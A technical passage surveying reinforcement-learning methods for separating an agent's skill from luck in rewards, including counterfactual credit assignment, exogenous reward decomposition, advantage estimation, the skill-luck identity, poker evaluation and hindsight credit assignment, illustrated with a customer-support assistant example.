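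### Counterfactual credit assignment

An input-dependent baseline requires someone to identify the input and record it. Mesnard and colleagues wanted the agent to learn which later events to include in the baseline. In their example, Alice joins a football game with strangers and plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. A standard policy gradient method reinforces everything Alice did. A baseline that includes Megan's skill would have predicted the win, so Alice's actions would get almost no credit for it. The baseline can include that skill, even though Alice learned of it only during the game, because her play did not cause it.

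Counterfactual credit assignment (CCA) computes a summary Φ of what happened in the episode and subtracts a value V(s, Φ) from the return. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests, as a simple case, that such a summary could record whether the day was rainy. If Φ is independent of the action given the state, the gradient estimate remains correct on average, and the mean squared advantage is no larger than with V(s) alone.

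Mesnard and colleagues also derive a formula for summaries that do depend on the action. It multiplies the baseline by

π(a | s) / P(a | s, Φ)

which compares the probability of the action before and after learning Φ. This correction removes the bias, but it can add variance, and it fails if Φ rules out an action that the policy might have taken. It could not rescue the thank-you baseline, because the absence of a note rules out a useful reply. CCA avoids the correction by making Φ independent of the action, so that the ratio is 1.

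#### Keeping the action out of the summary

CCA trains several networks together. A hindsight network reads the whole episode and produces Φ for each step, and a value network predicts the return from the state and Φ. The prediction error trains the hindsight network to include in Φ the events that influenced the return. This training alone would produce a very poor baseline, because the action also influenced the return, so Φ would include information about it.

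A classifier therefore tries to guess the action from the state and Φ. If Φ contains nothing about the action, the classifier can do no better than repeat the policy's own probabilities. The hindsight network pays a penalty for any difference:

Σ π(a | s) [ log π(a | s) − log h(a | s, Φ) ]

Here h is the classifier's estimate and the sum runs over actions. The classifier is trained only to make accurate estimates, while the hindsight network is trained to make those estimates uninformative. For the support assistant, the ideal summary would keep information about the customer's mood and contain none about the reply's quality.

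Another approach is to model the hidden luck and infer it from the result. If the company knew that a useful reply adds 1 to the rating and that moods contribute 3 or 7, it could conclude that a customer who gave 4 after a useful reply was gloomy. The company uses the reply to infer the mood, but the inferred mood does not depend on the reply. Mesnard and colleagues prove that even when the luck remains uncertain, a single random draw from its exact probability distribution given the result is independent of the action. But the proof requires a perfect model, and their experiments test the version with the classifier.

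#### Tests of the method

In the simplest test, the agent sees a number between −10 and 10 and has to choose the same number. Its reward is the negative squared error plus random noise. The agent also receives a list of values that mix information about the number, the choice and the noise. As the noise grew, a standard policy gradient method got much worse, while CCA extracted the noise from the list and was largely unaffected.

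In a second test, Key-to-Door, a large effect makes a small one hard to detect. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, then collects ten apples in the next. At the end, it earns 1 for opening a door if it has the key. In the high-variance version, each apple is worth 1 in some episodes and 10 in others. An agent that collects every apple but ignores the key earns either 10 or 100, so its average is 55. The table shows the credit for picking up the key and opening the door, compared with the credit for doing neither.

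| | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline, with key and door | +46 | −44 |
| Standard baseline, without | +45 | −45 |
| Baseline that knows the apples' value, with key and door | +1 | +1 |
| Baseline that knows the apples' value, without | 0 | 0 |

CCA learned to open the door quickly and consistently. A standard actor-critic method, which uses a learned state value as its baseline, needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening it. When the apples always had the same value, both methods solved the task. Inspecting one hindsight network showed that it attended mostly to the moments just after the agent picked up an apple and hardly at all to the door, as it should.

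The last test combined up to six tasks in each episode, with rewards from 2 to 100, and delayed the reward for each choice until the agent had started other tasks. CCA solved all of the tasks in under 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the actor-critic method could reliably solve only those with large rewards.

#### Where it fails

CCA did worse in the number-matching test when there was very little noise. The summary still contained some information about the action, so CCA attributed part of the agent's success to chance. Weakening the penalty sharply reduced performance. In the extreme case, the summary reveals the action completely, the baseline predicts every return, and the advantage is always zero. Mesnard and colleagues call this "a form of learned helplessness".

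The gradient is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the independence is exact, but training achieves it only approximately. A classifier too weak to detect a leak cannot penalise it. In a version of the number-matching test where several agents shared a reward, CCA beat the standard method but never reached the best policy. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) concludes that methods of this kind only partly separate skill from luck.

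### Replaying an episode with a different action

Researchers have recently tried to compute directly what would have happened if the agent had acted differently but the random events had been the same. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) generates alternative versions of a real episode, in which the policy draws new actions but the random events don't change. The baseline for each version is the average return of the others. In the support example, this would mean sending several different replies to the same customer in the same mood. An older method, RLOO, also averages over alternative versions, but each has its own random events.

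The gradient estimate is unbiased if the alternative versions are exact. It is also unbiased if the model differs from the real mechanism but gives the same probabilities for each next state. If a learned model makes errors, the bias is at most the average error in its predicted returns times the maximum norm of the score.

Whether the variance falls depends on how luck enters the return. Let σ_luck be the standard deviation of the part that is the same for every action, and let σ_inter measure how much luck changes the effect of an action. With m versions in total, Kim and colleagues guarantee a lower variance than RLOO if

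σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) σ_inter

With four versions, luck has to be about 3.8 times as large as the interaction. The mood in the main support example easily meets this condition because it adds the same amount to the rating whatever the reply is. The choice between a refund and instructions doesn't meet it, because the mood in that example changes which reply is better and adds no shared amount to both ratings.

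Kim and colleagues retested CCA on a similar number-matching task. It beat REINFORCE and RLOO under heavy noise, but its results varied widely between runs, perhaps because it has to balance learning the policy against the independence penalty. The replay method learned faster and more consistently, but exact replays require extra interactions with the environment. When many agents shared a reward and each needed its own replays, CCA did better for the same number of interactions. Replays from a learned model avoided most of the extra interactions and outperformed CCA.

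Kim and colleagues also trained agents on Chrome's dinosaur game, where the player avoids obstacles that appear at random. With exact simulations, agents trained with their method hit 3.3% of obstacles, compared with 7.3% for RLOO. With learned models, the figures were 3.8% and 7.9%. RLOO's results had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points across 15 runs, so a few very bad runs probably account for much of the difference. All these tasks are small, and they leave larger models and a combination with GRPO to future work.

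### The informativeness principle in contract theory

Economists met a similar problem when they studied how to pay people whose work they cannot observe. An employer sees the result, which depends on both effort and luck. If pay follows the result, the worker bears the risk of bad luck, and a worker who dislikes risk will demand higher pay in return. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when an additional signal would allow a better contract. He proved that a signal is valuable exactly when it carries information about the worker's action that the result does not already contain. It is worthless if

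P(result, signal | action) = P(result | action) × P(signal | result)

This is the informativeness principle. A signal can satisfy it even if the worker cannot influence the signal. Holmström's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine can also break down because of a component he cannot affect. An early breakdown is weaker evidence of poor work if that component caused it, so for the same running time, the best contract pays him more than if a part under his control had failed.

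Accountants have a rule, the controllability principle, that people's incentives should depend only on what they control. Taken literally, it would forbid a company from judging a manager against competitors or the state of the economy. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) argues that the rule should instead mean paying people on the most informative measure available. Outside factors already affect the measured result, so anything correlated with them can help filter them out. The same applies to the support assistant. It can't control the customer's mood, but the mood already affects the rating, and only a formula that includes the mood can remove that effect.

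A baseline has to meet a stricter condition than a signal in a contract. It must leave the expected gradient of an existing reward unchanged, whereas an employer can design the whole pay formula to encourage the right action. For example, a thank-you note may be good evidence that an employee helped a customer, so it could belong in the employee's contract, but it makes a harmful baseline because the reply affects it. Noise is a problem in reinforcement learning because training then needs more samples, whereas in Holmström's model it is a problem because the worker dislikes risk, and a worker who did not mind risk could bear all of it.

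According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists regard the principle as the most robust result in this field, and several have used it to test whether chief executives' pay is efficient. Holmström warns against applying it mechanically. Comparing colleagues can discourage them from cooperating, and removing all effects of oil prices from an oil executive's pay would distort investment decisions, which should respond to those prices. A valid baseline avoids the second problem because it subtracts the same amount whichever action the policy takes at that step, so a good response to the oil price still earns more than a bad one.

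## Splitting the reward into a controlled and an uncontrolled part

A baseline corrects each update but leaves the reward unchanged. A trainer can also remove the uncontrolled component from the reward, which helps methods that have no baseline. Q-learning, for example, estimates the values Q(s, a) and favours the action with the highest estimate. If a customer's mood or a city's traffic affects the reward, the estimates have to include that effect, although it is the same for every action. In 2018, Dietterich and colleagues proved that a trainer can often leave out such effects without changing which policy is best. Trimponias and Dietterich developed the idea further in *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards*.

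### The decomposition theorem

The theorem requires that the exogenous variables x evolve independently of the action and of the rest of the state, e, and that the reward be a sum, r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a). If the rewards are random, these terms are their expected values.

Let V(e, x; h) be the expected return of the best policy with h steps left. The Bellman equation calculates it from the values of the states that may come next:

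V(e, x; h) = max over a of { r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a) + γ E[ V(e′, x′; h − 1) ] }

According to the theorem, this value is always the sum of an exogenous part V_exo(x; h) and an endogenous part V_end(e, x; h). The proof works backwards from the last step. With one step left there is no future to consider, and r_exo(x) is the same for every action, so it can move outside the maximum:

V(e, x; 1) = r_exo(x) + max over a of r_end(e, x, a)

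Now suppose the value splits in this way with h − 1 steps left. The expected future value is then E[V_exo(x′; h − 1)] + E[V_end(e′, x′; h − 1)]. The first term is an average over x′, whose distribution depends only on x, so no action can change it. It moves outside the maximum along with r_exo(x), which leaves two separate equations:

V_exo(x; h) = r_exo(x) + γ E[ V_exo(x′; h − 1) ]

V_end(e, x; h) = max over a of { r_end(e, x, a) + γ E[ V_end(e′, x′; h − 1) ] }

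The exogenous equation has no maximum over actions because it describes a Markov reward process, which has no actions. The endogenous equation describes an ordinary decision problem with a different reward, and any policy that is optimal for it is also optimal for the original problem.

The same argument applies to a fixed policy if the policy's own actions replace the maximum. Removing r_exo therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount from any given state. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best in the endogenous problem also falls 0.1 short in the original, so the result is useful even if training never reaches the optimum.

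The policy may still need to observe x, because it appears in the endogenous equation. In the 2018 experiments, every learner observed the full state, and only the reward differed.

The theorem also means that, if x is exogenous, an error in r_exo does not change the best policy. If a trainer subtracts some other function of x, the difference stays in the endogenous reward. This can make learning noisier, but it cannot make a worse policy look better on average.

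For a plain policy gradient, removing the exogenous reward is equivalent to using an input-dependent baseline equal to the discounted sum of future exogenous rewards. Unlike the learned baselines of Mao and colleagues, this one doesn't require replaying the same inputs, because a trainer can estimate r_exo from ordinary records.

### When removal reduces the variance

Removing the exogenous reward never changes the best policy, but it can make learning slower. Write X for the exogenous return and E for the endogenous one. The variance of the full return is

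Var(X + E) = Var(X) + Var(E) + 2 Cov(X, E)

Removal leaves Var(E), so it lowers the variance only if

Var(X) > −2 Cov(X, E)

The condition can fail when the two returns tend to move in opposite directions. Suppose an agent sets the spa prices at a seaside hotel that also has a beach bar. Guests go to the bar when it is sunny and to the spa when it rains. If bar income has a variance of 4, spa income has a variance of 9 and their covariance is −3, total income has a variance of 4 + 9 − 6 = 7. Subtracting the bar's income raises the variance to 9, because good days at the bar had been offsetting bad days at the spa. The trainer then needs 29% more trials to estimate a policy's value equally well, according to the Chebyshev bound that Dietterich and colleagues use.

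The trainer doesn't have to subtract all of the exogenous return. Subtracting a share c of it leaves a variance of

(1 − c)² Var(X) + Var(E) + 2(1 − c) Cov(X, E)

The variance is smallest at c = 1 + Cov(X, E)/Var(X). In the hotel example, this makes c a quarter and the variance 6.75. The table compares this result with those for other values of c and other covariances.

| Share of the exogenous return subtracted | Covariance −3 | Covariance 0 | Covariance +3 |
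|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 13 | 19 |
| A quarter | 6.75 | 11.25 | 15.75 |
| All | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.75 times | 15.75 | 11.25 | 6.75 |

When the exogenous and endogenous returns have positive covariance, the best multiple of the exogenous return to subtract is greater than one, because the exogenous return also predicts part of the endogenous return. The covariance depends on the policy, so the best multiple can change during training.

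By the condition above, full removal can increase the variance only if the standard deviation of the endogenous return is more than half that of the exogenous return, because a correlation can't be lower than −1. Removal is therefore safest when the exogenous return varies much more than the endogenous return, which is also when it interferes most with learning. In the support example, the mood has a standard deviation of 2 and the value of the reply has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so removing the mood always reduces the variance, however the two are correlated.

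Dietterich and colleagues also derive formulas for calculating the variances and the covariance backwards from the last step, as the Bellman equation does for values. A trainer with a model of the environment can use these formulas to check the condition in every state. If the exogenous reward averages zero in every state, removing it helps whenever it varies.

The condition concerns the variance of returns, which Dietterich and colleagues argue is closely related to how hard it is to fit a value function or estimate a policy gradient. Removing the uncontrolled reward may have a different effect if the trainer already uses a good baseline. In the hotel example, a baseline equal to the average total income given the bar's actual income would leave a variance of at most 6.75, whether or not the trainer had removed the bar's income first.

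### Finding the exogenous part

In some applications, an engineer can simply list the exogenous variables. In others, they are mixed into the measurements. One of the 2018 test problems has an exogenous variable X and an endogenous variable E, but the learner observes only two mixtures:

s₁ = 0.4X + 0.6E

s₂ = 0.7X + 0.3E

The action affects both measurements, so testing each one separately would find nothing exogenous. But 2s₂ − s₁ equals X, and the discovery algorithms search for such combinations.

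The learner begins by training on the full reward and recording each state, action, reward and next state. An algorithm then looks for the largest set of linear combinations of the state variables whose next values are independent of the action and the endogenous state, given their own current values. Dietterich and colleagues test for dependence with a measure based on partial correlation, the linear relationship that remains between two quantities after accounting for others. They accept a set if this measure is below a threshold, usually 0.05. Conditional mutual information would be ideal because it is zero only when there is no dependence of any kind, but it is hard to optimise.

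The global algorithm first tries to treat the whole state as exogenous. If no choice of combinations passes the test, it searches for a set with one dimension fewer, repeating until a set passes or none remain. For a state with many variables, this can require many difficult optimisations. The stepwise algorithm is faster because it finds one combination at a time, but it assumes that each new combination's next value depends only on itself and those found earlier. Two exogenous variables that influence each other can violate this assumption. Dietterich and colleagues had no theory of how much harm this does, so they relied on experiments.

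Once the exogenous combinations are known, a linear regression predicts the reward from them. The learner subtracts this prediction from the reward and trains on the residual.

This regression can work better than removing the true exogenous reward. In the hotel example, regressing total income on bar income gives a slope of (4 − 3)/4, or a quarter, which is the best share to subtract because regression minimises the residual variance. In a problem with many steps, the regression minimises the variance of single rewards, not of whole returns, so its slope may not be the best share for the return.

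### Experiments with Q-learning and PPO

The 2018 experiments compared Q-learning on the full reward with Q-learning on the residual. In the simulated phone network, the policies learned using both discovery algorithms converged after 165 steps. By then, Q-learning on the full reward had achieved only 73% of their improvement over the manufacturer's recommended settings, and it needed another 90 steps to match them.

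Removing the exogenous reward also made learning much faster in the toy commuting problem and in a linear system with three exogenous variables and two endogenous ones. In both, the learners came close to an "oracle" that received the true endogenous reward. A larger system had 15 variables of each kind, mixed at random. The endogenous reward fell during the first 1,000 steps, while every learner trained on the full reward. After the algorithms had removed the exogenous part, the learners that used them did far better than the one that still trained on the full reward. The learner that used the global algorithm also beat the oracle.

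Dietterich and colleagues also designed a problem to violate the covariance condition. The exogenous reward was highest when X was near −3, and the endogenous reward was highest when E was near 3. Because X also pushed E up slightly, the two rewards tended to move in opposite directions. The exogenous return had a variance of 0.235, well below the 0.388 needed for removal to help. As the theory predicted, the oracle learned more slowly than the learner with the full reward. But the two discovery algorithms did as well as the learner with the full reward. Dietterich and colleagues attribute this to additional exogenous variation they hadn't known about. The regression may have contributed too, since it subtracts less of the exogenous reward when that reward offsets the endogenous one.

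None of the learners in this problem or the 30-dimensional one ran long enough to find the best policy, so these results show faster early learning but provide little evidence about the final outcome.

Trimponias and Dietterich later tested the approach with PPO, a policy gradient method, on a variety of synthetic problems. Their algorithms, which had to discover the exogenous part during training, found large exogenous subspaces and sped up learning substantially. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* also proves that the discovery algorithms are correct when the observed state is a linear mixture of the exogenous and endogenous variables. The evidence Dietterich described in a lecture on the work in April 2026 still came from synthetic problems. The phone network, simulated from real records, remains the test closest to practical use.

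### Where the method can fail

#### Rewards that do not add up

Any reward can be written as a function of x plus a remainder, since the remainder may also depend on x. In practice, the usefulness of the split depends on how much variance the function of x can remove. Suppose the support customer's rating is the mood multiplied by the value of the reply, so that a useful reply earns 3 from a gloomy customer and 7 from a cheerful one, and a useless reply earns 0 from either. If the assistant sends both replies equally often, the rating has a variance of 8.25. The trainer can remove the most variance by subtracting the average rating for each mood, 1.5 or 3.5. This leaves a variance of 7.25, a reduction of 12%, compared with 94% when mood and reply add. Most of the variance remains because the mood now determines how much the reply affects the rating.

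*Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* studies problems in which the exogenous variables are random and the endogenous ones follow a known rule once the exogenous ones are given. In inventory control, for example, customer demand is random, but tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus deliveries minus sales. The paper proves that any decision process with finitely many states and actions has an equivalent of this form. One can picture the randomness as a table, drawn before each step, that lists the next state for every possible state and action. The table is exogenous, and the action only determines which entry applies. Exogenous structure alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a trainer can subtract anything from the reward, because the table's effect here depends entirely on the action.

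#### Nonlinear influence

A test based on correlation can miss an action's effect. Suppose customers return in a worse mood if the last reply was too short or too long. If the records contain as many replies that are too short as too long, the correlation between length and later mood is zero, even though length affects mood. The algorithm could then classify mood as exogenous. Trainers could use a test that detects nonlinear dependence, but such tests usually need more data and are harder to optimise over many combinations.

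#### Small effects that accumulate

Even in a linear system, a test of one step at a time can hide a large influence. Suppose a variable changes according to

x′ = 0.9x + 0.09a + noise

where the noise has a variance of 0.16 and the recorded actions are +1 or −1 at random. The action explains less than 5% of the variation in x′ that x leaves unexplained, so a test with a threshold of that size would treat the variable as exogenous. But a policy that always chose +1 would raise the variable's long-run average by 0.9, about one standard deviation of its usual fluctuations. A policy trained to maximise return may well discover this, whereas random exploration rarely pushes in one direction for long.

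A stricter threshold reduces the danger but requires more data, because the estimated correlation is rarely exactly zero even for a truly exogenous variable. With few records, no variable would pass a very strict test, so nothing would be removed.

#### The cost of a wrong classification

Treating an exogenous variable as endogenous only leaves its noise in the reward. The opposite mistake is more serious, because the best policy for the new reward can be a bad policy for the original one.

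Suppose an assistant can answer a customer on Monday curtly or patiently. The curt reply earns a reward of 1 on Monday because it is quicker, and the patient one earns 0. The same customer returns on Thursday, and their mood adds 3 to the rating if Monday's reply was curt or 7 if it was patient. With no discounting, the patient reply earns 7 in total and the curt one earns 4. If the company subtracts the effect of Thursday's mood, the totals become 0 for the patient reply and 1 for the curt one, and more training would only make the assistant more consistently curt.

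The company will not notice the mistake if its records contain too few curt replies to show their effect on Thursday's mood. Dietterich and colleagues left open how an agent should explore to discover which parts of the state are exogenous.

### Learning with many irrelevant variables

Efroni and colleagues study the exploration problem in a simpler setting, where exogenous variables affect neither the reward nor the endogenous variables. They call this setting the exogenous Markov decision process, or ExoMDP. The state has d factors, each with S possible values. The agent can influence at most k of these factors, but it isn't told which.

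A standard method that treats every combination of values as a separate state needs a number of episodes that grows with S^d. With 100 two-valued factors, that is about 10³⁰ states. If only five factors matter and the agent knows which, there are just 32. Efroni and colleagues designed an algorithm, ExoRL, that comes close to this without knowing the factors in advance. The number of episodes it needs is at most

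poly(S^k, A, H, log d) × (1/ε² + 1/η²)

where poly stands for a polynomial, A is the number of actions, H is the length of an episode and ε is the permitted shortfall from the best policy. The last quantity, η, measures how hard the endogenous states are to reach. For each one that can be reached at all, some policy must reach it with a probability of at least η. Doubling the number of factors from 100 to 200 squares the number of states, but log d rises only from 4.6 to 5.3.

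An agent can't finish testing for irrelevant factors before it starts to explore, because some influences show up only in states that are hard to reach. It also can't explore with just any policy, because the policy itself can create correlations. If a hiker turns left whenever birds fly east, the hiker's position becomes correlated with the birds, although neither affects the other.

ExoRL deals with both problems by building a small collection of exploration policies, one time step at a time. Together, the policies reach every reachable endogenous state with nearly the highest possible probability. Each policy responds only to factors that have passed a statistical test for being endogenous, so it can't create false links with the birds. ExoRL uses the policies for earlier steps to gather data for the next test. Once the collection is complete, a second phase uses it to find a policy that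 earns a high reward.

The algorithm does not have to prove that a factor is exogenous. It can leave out an endogenous factor if the remaining ones are enough for exploration. A trainer who wants to subtract an exogenous reward cannot do this, because any endogenous factor left out would be treated as exogenous. The guarantee assumes a finite state space, a known upper limit on k and lower limit on η, and a reward with no exogenous part. Under these assumptions, irrelevant observations need not make learning much harder, but the guarantee does not cover noise in the reward.

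### The advantage without exogenous variables

A trainer can also avoid the exogenous reward by estimating the advantage directly. With the split from the decomposition theorem, the values under a given policy are

Q(e, x, a) = V_exo(x) + Q_end(e, x, a)

V(e, x) = V_exo(x) + V_end(e, x)

and their difference is

A(e, x, a) = Q_end(e, x, a) − V_end(e, x)

The exogenous value cancels out of the advantage. In the support example, when the assistant sends both replies equally often, a useful reply has a value of 4 with a gloomy customer and 8 with a cheerful one, but its advantage is 0.5 with both. A network therefore has to account for mood to estimate values, but not to estimate advantages.

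Pan and Schölkopf showed in *Learning Endogenous Representation in Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Estimation* (2023) that the advantage in an ExoMDP depends only on endogenous variables, whereas the value functions Q and V can also depend on exogenous ones. In a toy problem, they found that estimating the advantage directly can help a network learn an internal representation that does not change with the exogenous variables. Estimating Q and V separately and subtracting them would lose much of this benefit, because both estimates would include the exogenous part and their errors might not cancel.

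The result depends on how strictly the exogenous and endogenous variables are separated. If the mood determines whether a refund or a set of instructions is better, the advantage of a refund depends on the mood, even though the mood is causally exogenous. The advantage of the current action may also depend on an exogenous variable indirectly, if the policy's later actions depend on that variable and their value depends on what the agent does now. An exogenous variable drops out of the advantage completely only if it does not affect the endogenous reward, the endogenous variables or the policy's choices.

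The idea belongs to a line of work that treats the advantage as a measure of what an action causes. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a paper on how the advantage helps agents learn causal representations of the state, traces this work to two 2022 studies. Corcoll and Vicente used the advantage to distinguish an agent's effects on its surroundings from outside influences. Pan and colleagues interpreted the advantage as an action's causal effect on the return. They also introduced Direct Advantage Estimation, which learns the advantage from recorded episodes without first learning a value function.

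Direct Advantage Estimation has since made deep reinforcement learning more sample-efficient, but *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) identifies two obstacles to its wider use. The method has to model next-state probabilities, which takes a lot of computation, and it assumes that the agent observes the full state of the environment. A support assistant usually can't observe the full state, because it can judge the customer's mood only from their words.

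## Separating skill from luck in single actions

Many actions and chance events contribute to an episode's single return. Suppose two people each buy a lottery ticket and only one wins. The winner's choice of numbers led to the prize, but both choices had the same expected value, so the difference in their outcomes is luck. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) uses this example to introduce a formula that divides any return exactly between the agent's actions and chance events.

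The total return alone is not enough to separate skill from luck. If a skilful episode and a lucky one both end with a return of 1, a method that uses only the total must treat them alike. *ECHO* (2026), a paper on training language agents, proves more generally that no function of the total return can recover differences in credit between episodes with the same return.

### The skill-luck identity

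The agent's part of the return is the sum of its advantages. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2022) explains why an advantage can count as the causal effect of an action. A causal effect compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Because an agent with many possible actions has many alternatives, the paper compares the chosen action with what the policy normally does, which gives Q(s, a) − V(s). This comparison is valid if the agent observes the full state, because then no hidden factor can influence both the action and the return. *DeltaTrace* (2026) obtains the same quantity by comparing the chosen action with a second action drawn from the policy. The average difference between their returns equals the advantage.

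For the rest of the return, Pan and Schölkopf treat the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary player called nature. The agent picks an action a in state s, and nature then picks the next state s′ according to fixed probabilities. Nature has an advantage too, which measures how much better its pick is for the agent than its average pick:

B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

In this version the state and action determine the reward r(s, a), so all the chance is in the next state. Since Q(s, a) is the reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, the agent's advantage is

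A(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ] − V(s)

Adding γB replaces the expected value of the next state with its actual value:

A(s, a) + γ B(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γ V(s′) − V(s)

Now multiply this equation by γᵗ for each step t and add up the whole episode. The value of each state after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Only the rewards and the starting value remain, so

G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ [ A(sₜ, aₜ) + γ B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

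The return equals the starting value plus skill plus luck. This holds for every single episode, not just on average.

A small problem illustrates the identity. The agent's first action takes it to a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, its last action determines the reward, with one choice giving 1 and the other 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss on arrival sets the reward to 1 or 0, and the last action has no effect. There is no discounting, and the policy chooses actions at random.

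| Episode | Starting value | Choice of branch | Coin toss | Last action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, right last action | 0.5 | 0 | none | +0.5 | 1 |
| Skill branch, wrong last action | 0.5 | 0 | none | −0.5 | 0 |
| Luck branch, toss won | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Luck branch, toss lost | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

REINFORCE without a baseline would reinforce the last action equally after either reward of 1, whereas the identity credits that action only on the skill branch.

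The choice of branch gets no credit because both branches are worth 0.5 to an agent that acts at random. Skill in this sense is always relative to the current policy. If the agent learns to pick the right last action 90% of the time but still chooses between the branches at random, the skill branch is worth 0.9 and the start 0.7. Choosing the skill branch then has an advantage of 0.2, and picking the right last action has an advantage of only 0.1.

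Luck here can depend on the action, so it differs slightly from an uncontrolled component. For example, the agent faces the coin toss only if it takes the luck branch. But nature's advantage averages zero after every action, so subtracting it leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. Baselines that use later events, such as those of Mesnard and colleagues, must instead be independent of the action.

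What counts as luck also depends on what the agent observes. In 2026, Pan and Schölkopf extended the identity to random rewards and to agents that see only part of the state. The history of observations, h, replaces the state, and luck becomes

B = r + γ V(h′) − Q(h, a)

Suppose the support assistant sends both replies equally often, and a cheerful customer gives a useful reply an 8. If the assistant can see the customer's mood, the rating splits into a starting value of 7.5, skill of 0.5 and no luck. If it can't see the mood, the starting value is 5.5, skill is still 0.5 and luck is 2, while a gloomy customer's rating of 4 for the same reply has luck of −2.

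### Earlier uses in poker

Poker researchers used the same idea years earlier to measure who plays better. In *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006) describe a hand in which Alice holds two jacks and Bob holds a six and a five. Two of the first three shared cards are sixes, and Bob wins nine small bets (the unit of betting). They conclude that Alice outplayed Bob, because she lost less than a typical player would have with those cards.

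The method subtracts the luck of the cards from a player's winnings. It uses a value function to estimate how much each card helped. Because the rules of poker give the exact probability of every card, the method can subtract the average of this estimate over all possible cards, so the luck term averages zero even if the estimate is poor. A better estimate only lowers the variance. Over 70,000 hands that a program played against itself, the standard deviation fell from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets per hand. Without the correction, an equally precise result would take more than five times as many hands.

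White and Bowling (2009), in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, wrote a player's winnings as the sum of skill, luck and the value of the player's position, the same three parts as the later identity. They learned the value function from past hands instead of having a poker expert write it. On hands between a program and human players, their best estimator reduced the standard deviation from 5.67 to 2.17.

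A successor called AIVAT also uses the known strategies of players, such as the program being tested. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), AIVAT cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten in its original tests, and researchers used this family of methods to evaluate the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus. The gain shrinks when fewer strategies are known. All these methods rely on known probabilities for the cards, and a company has no such probabilities for its customers' moods.

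### Learning the two parts from data

When the probabilities are unknown, an agent can learn the terms of the identity by regression. Pan and Schölkopf train networks for V, A and B to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the identity over recorded episodes. They require the agent's advantages to average zero over the policy's actions and nature's to average zero over the possible next states. Without the second constraint, the networks could fit every return perfectly by attributing all of it to luck.

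The identity holds whichever policy chose the actions, so the episodes can come from an older policy. Other methods often reweight old episodes, which can add a lot of variance, or cut them short. This method doesn't need either step, provided the episodes cover the relevant transitions.

Pan and Schölkopf tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. In the deterministic games, the luck term made no difference, as expected. In the games with chance events, the full method did better than a version without the luck term, which did better than one that ignored both skill and luck.

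The constraint on luck takes the most computation. To model the possible next states, the 2024 version learned to reconstruct whole observations. Pan and Schölkopf's 2026 version predicts only a compact summary of the next observation. On 47 Atari games, the new agent performed about as well as Rainbow, a strong earlier method, with a tenth of the data. It also had a much deeper network and a memory of past observations, so the treatment of luck explains only part of that result.

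### Hindsight credit assignment

Another way to assign credit is to ask how much we can infer about an action from its outcome. If someone is dry after an afternoon shower, we can infer that they probably took an umbrella that morning, but not what they had for lunch. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a method called hindsight credit assignment. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later form that uses rewards as the outcomes.

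The method learns a hindsight model h(a | s, R), the probability that the agent chose action a in state s given that the reward R followed. Bayes' rule connects this probability to the effect of the action:

P(R | s, a) = P(R | s) × h(a | s, R) / π(a | s)

Multiplying both sides by R and summing over all possible rewards gives, for a one-step task,

Q(s, a) = E[ R × h(a | s, R) / π(a | s) ]

The method averages over episodes in which the policy chose its own action, so one episode provides information about every action, including those the agent did not take. For longer tasks, it applies the same ratio to each later reward and adds up the discounted results.

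On the skill branch of the small problem, a reward of 1 means the agent chose the right last action, so the ratio is 2 for that action and 0 for the other. On the luck branch, the reward does not depend on the last action, so both ratios are 1. The update for the last action is then R times the average score, which is zero, so the noise is removed from each update and not just from the average.

The method helps only when the outcome leaves some doubt about the action. If the hindsight model can always identify the action, the update is the same as in REINFORCE. This often happens when the outcome is a future state, because a state can preserve traces of earlier actions even when those traces are irrelevant to the reward. In 2023, Meulemans and colleagues therefore proposed Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), which can use future rewards as the outcomes instead. But a reward can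 also identify the action. In the support example, every rating of 4 or 8 follows a useful reply and every rating of 3 or 7 follows a useless one, so hindsight would remove none of the noise from mood.

#### Noise from immediate rewards

COCOA applies the hindsight ratio only to later rewards. It handles the immediate reward as REINFORCE does, so it does not need to learn a model of immediate rewards. Ramesh and colleagues found that the immediate-reward term can dominate the update when immediate rewards are noisy. Their method, Reward Hindsight Credit Assignment (R-HCA), applies the ratio to the immediate reward as well.

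One experiment compared COCOA and R-HCA on a choice between two actions with average rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. The reward noise had a standard deviation of 5, ten times the size of either average. When the policy chose both actions equally often, the variance of the gradient estimate was 5.99 with COCOA, which is identical to REINFORCE in a one-step task, and 0.11 with R-HCA. When it chose the better action 90% of the time, the variances were 2.17 with COCOA and 0.01 with R-HCA.

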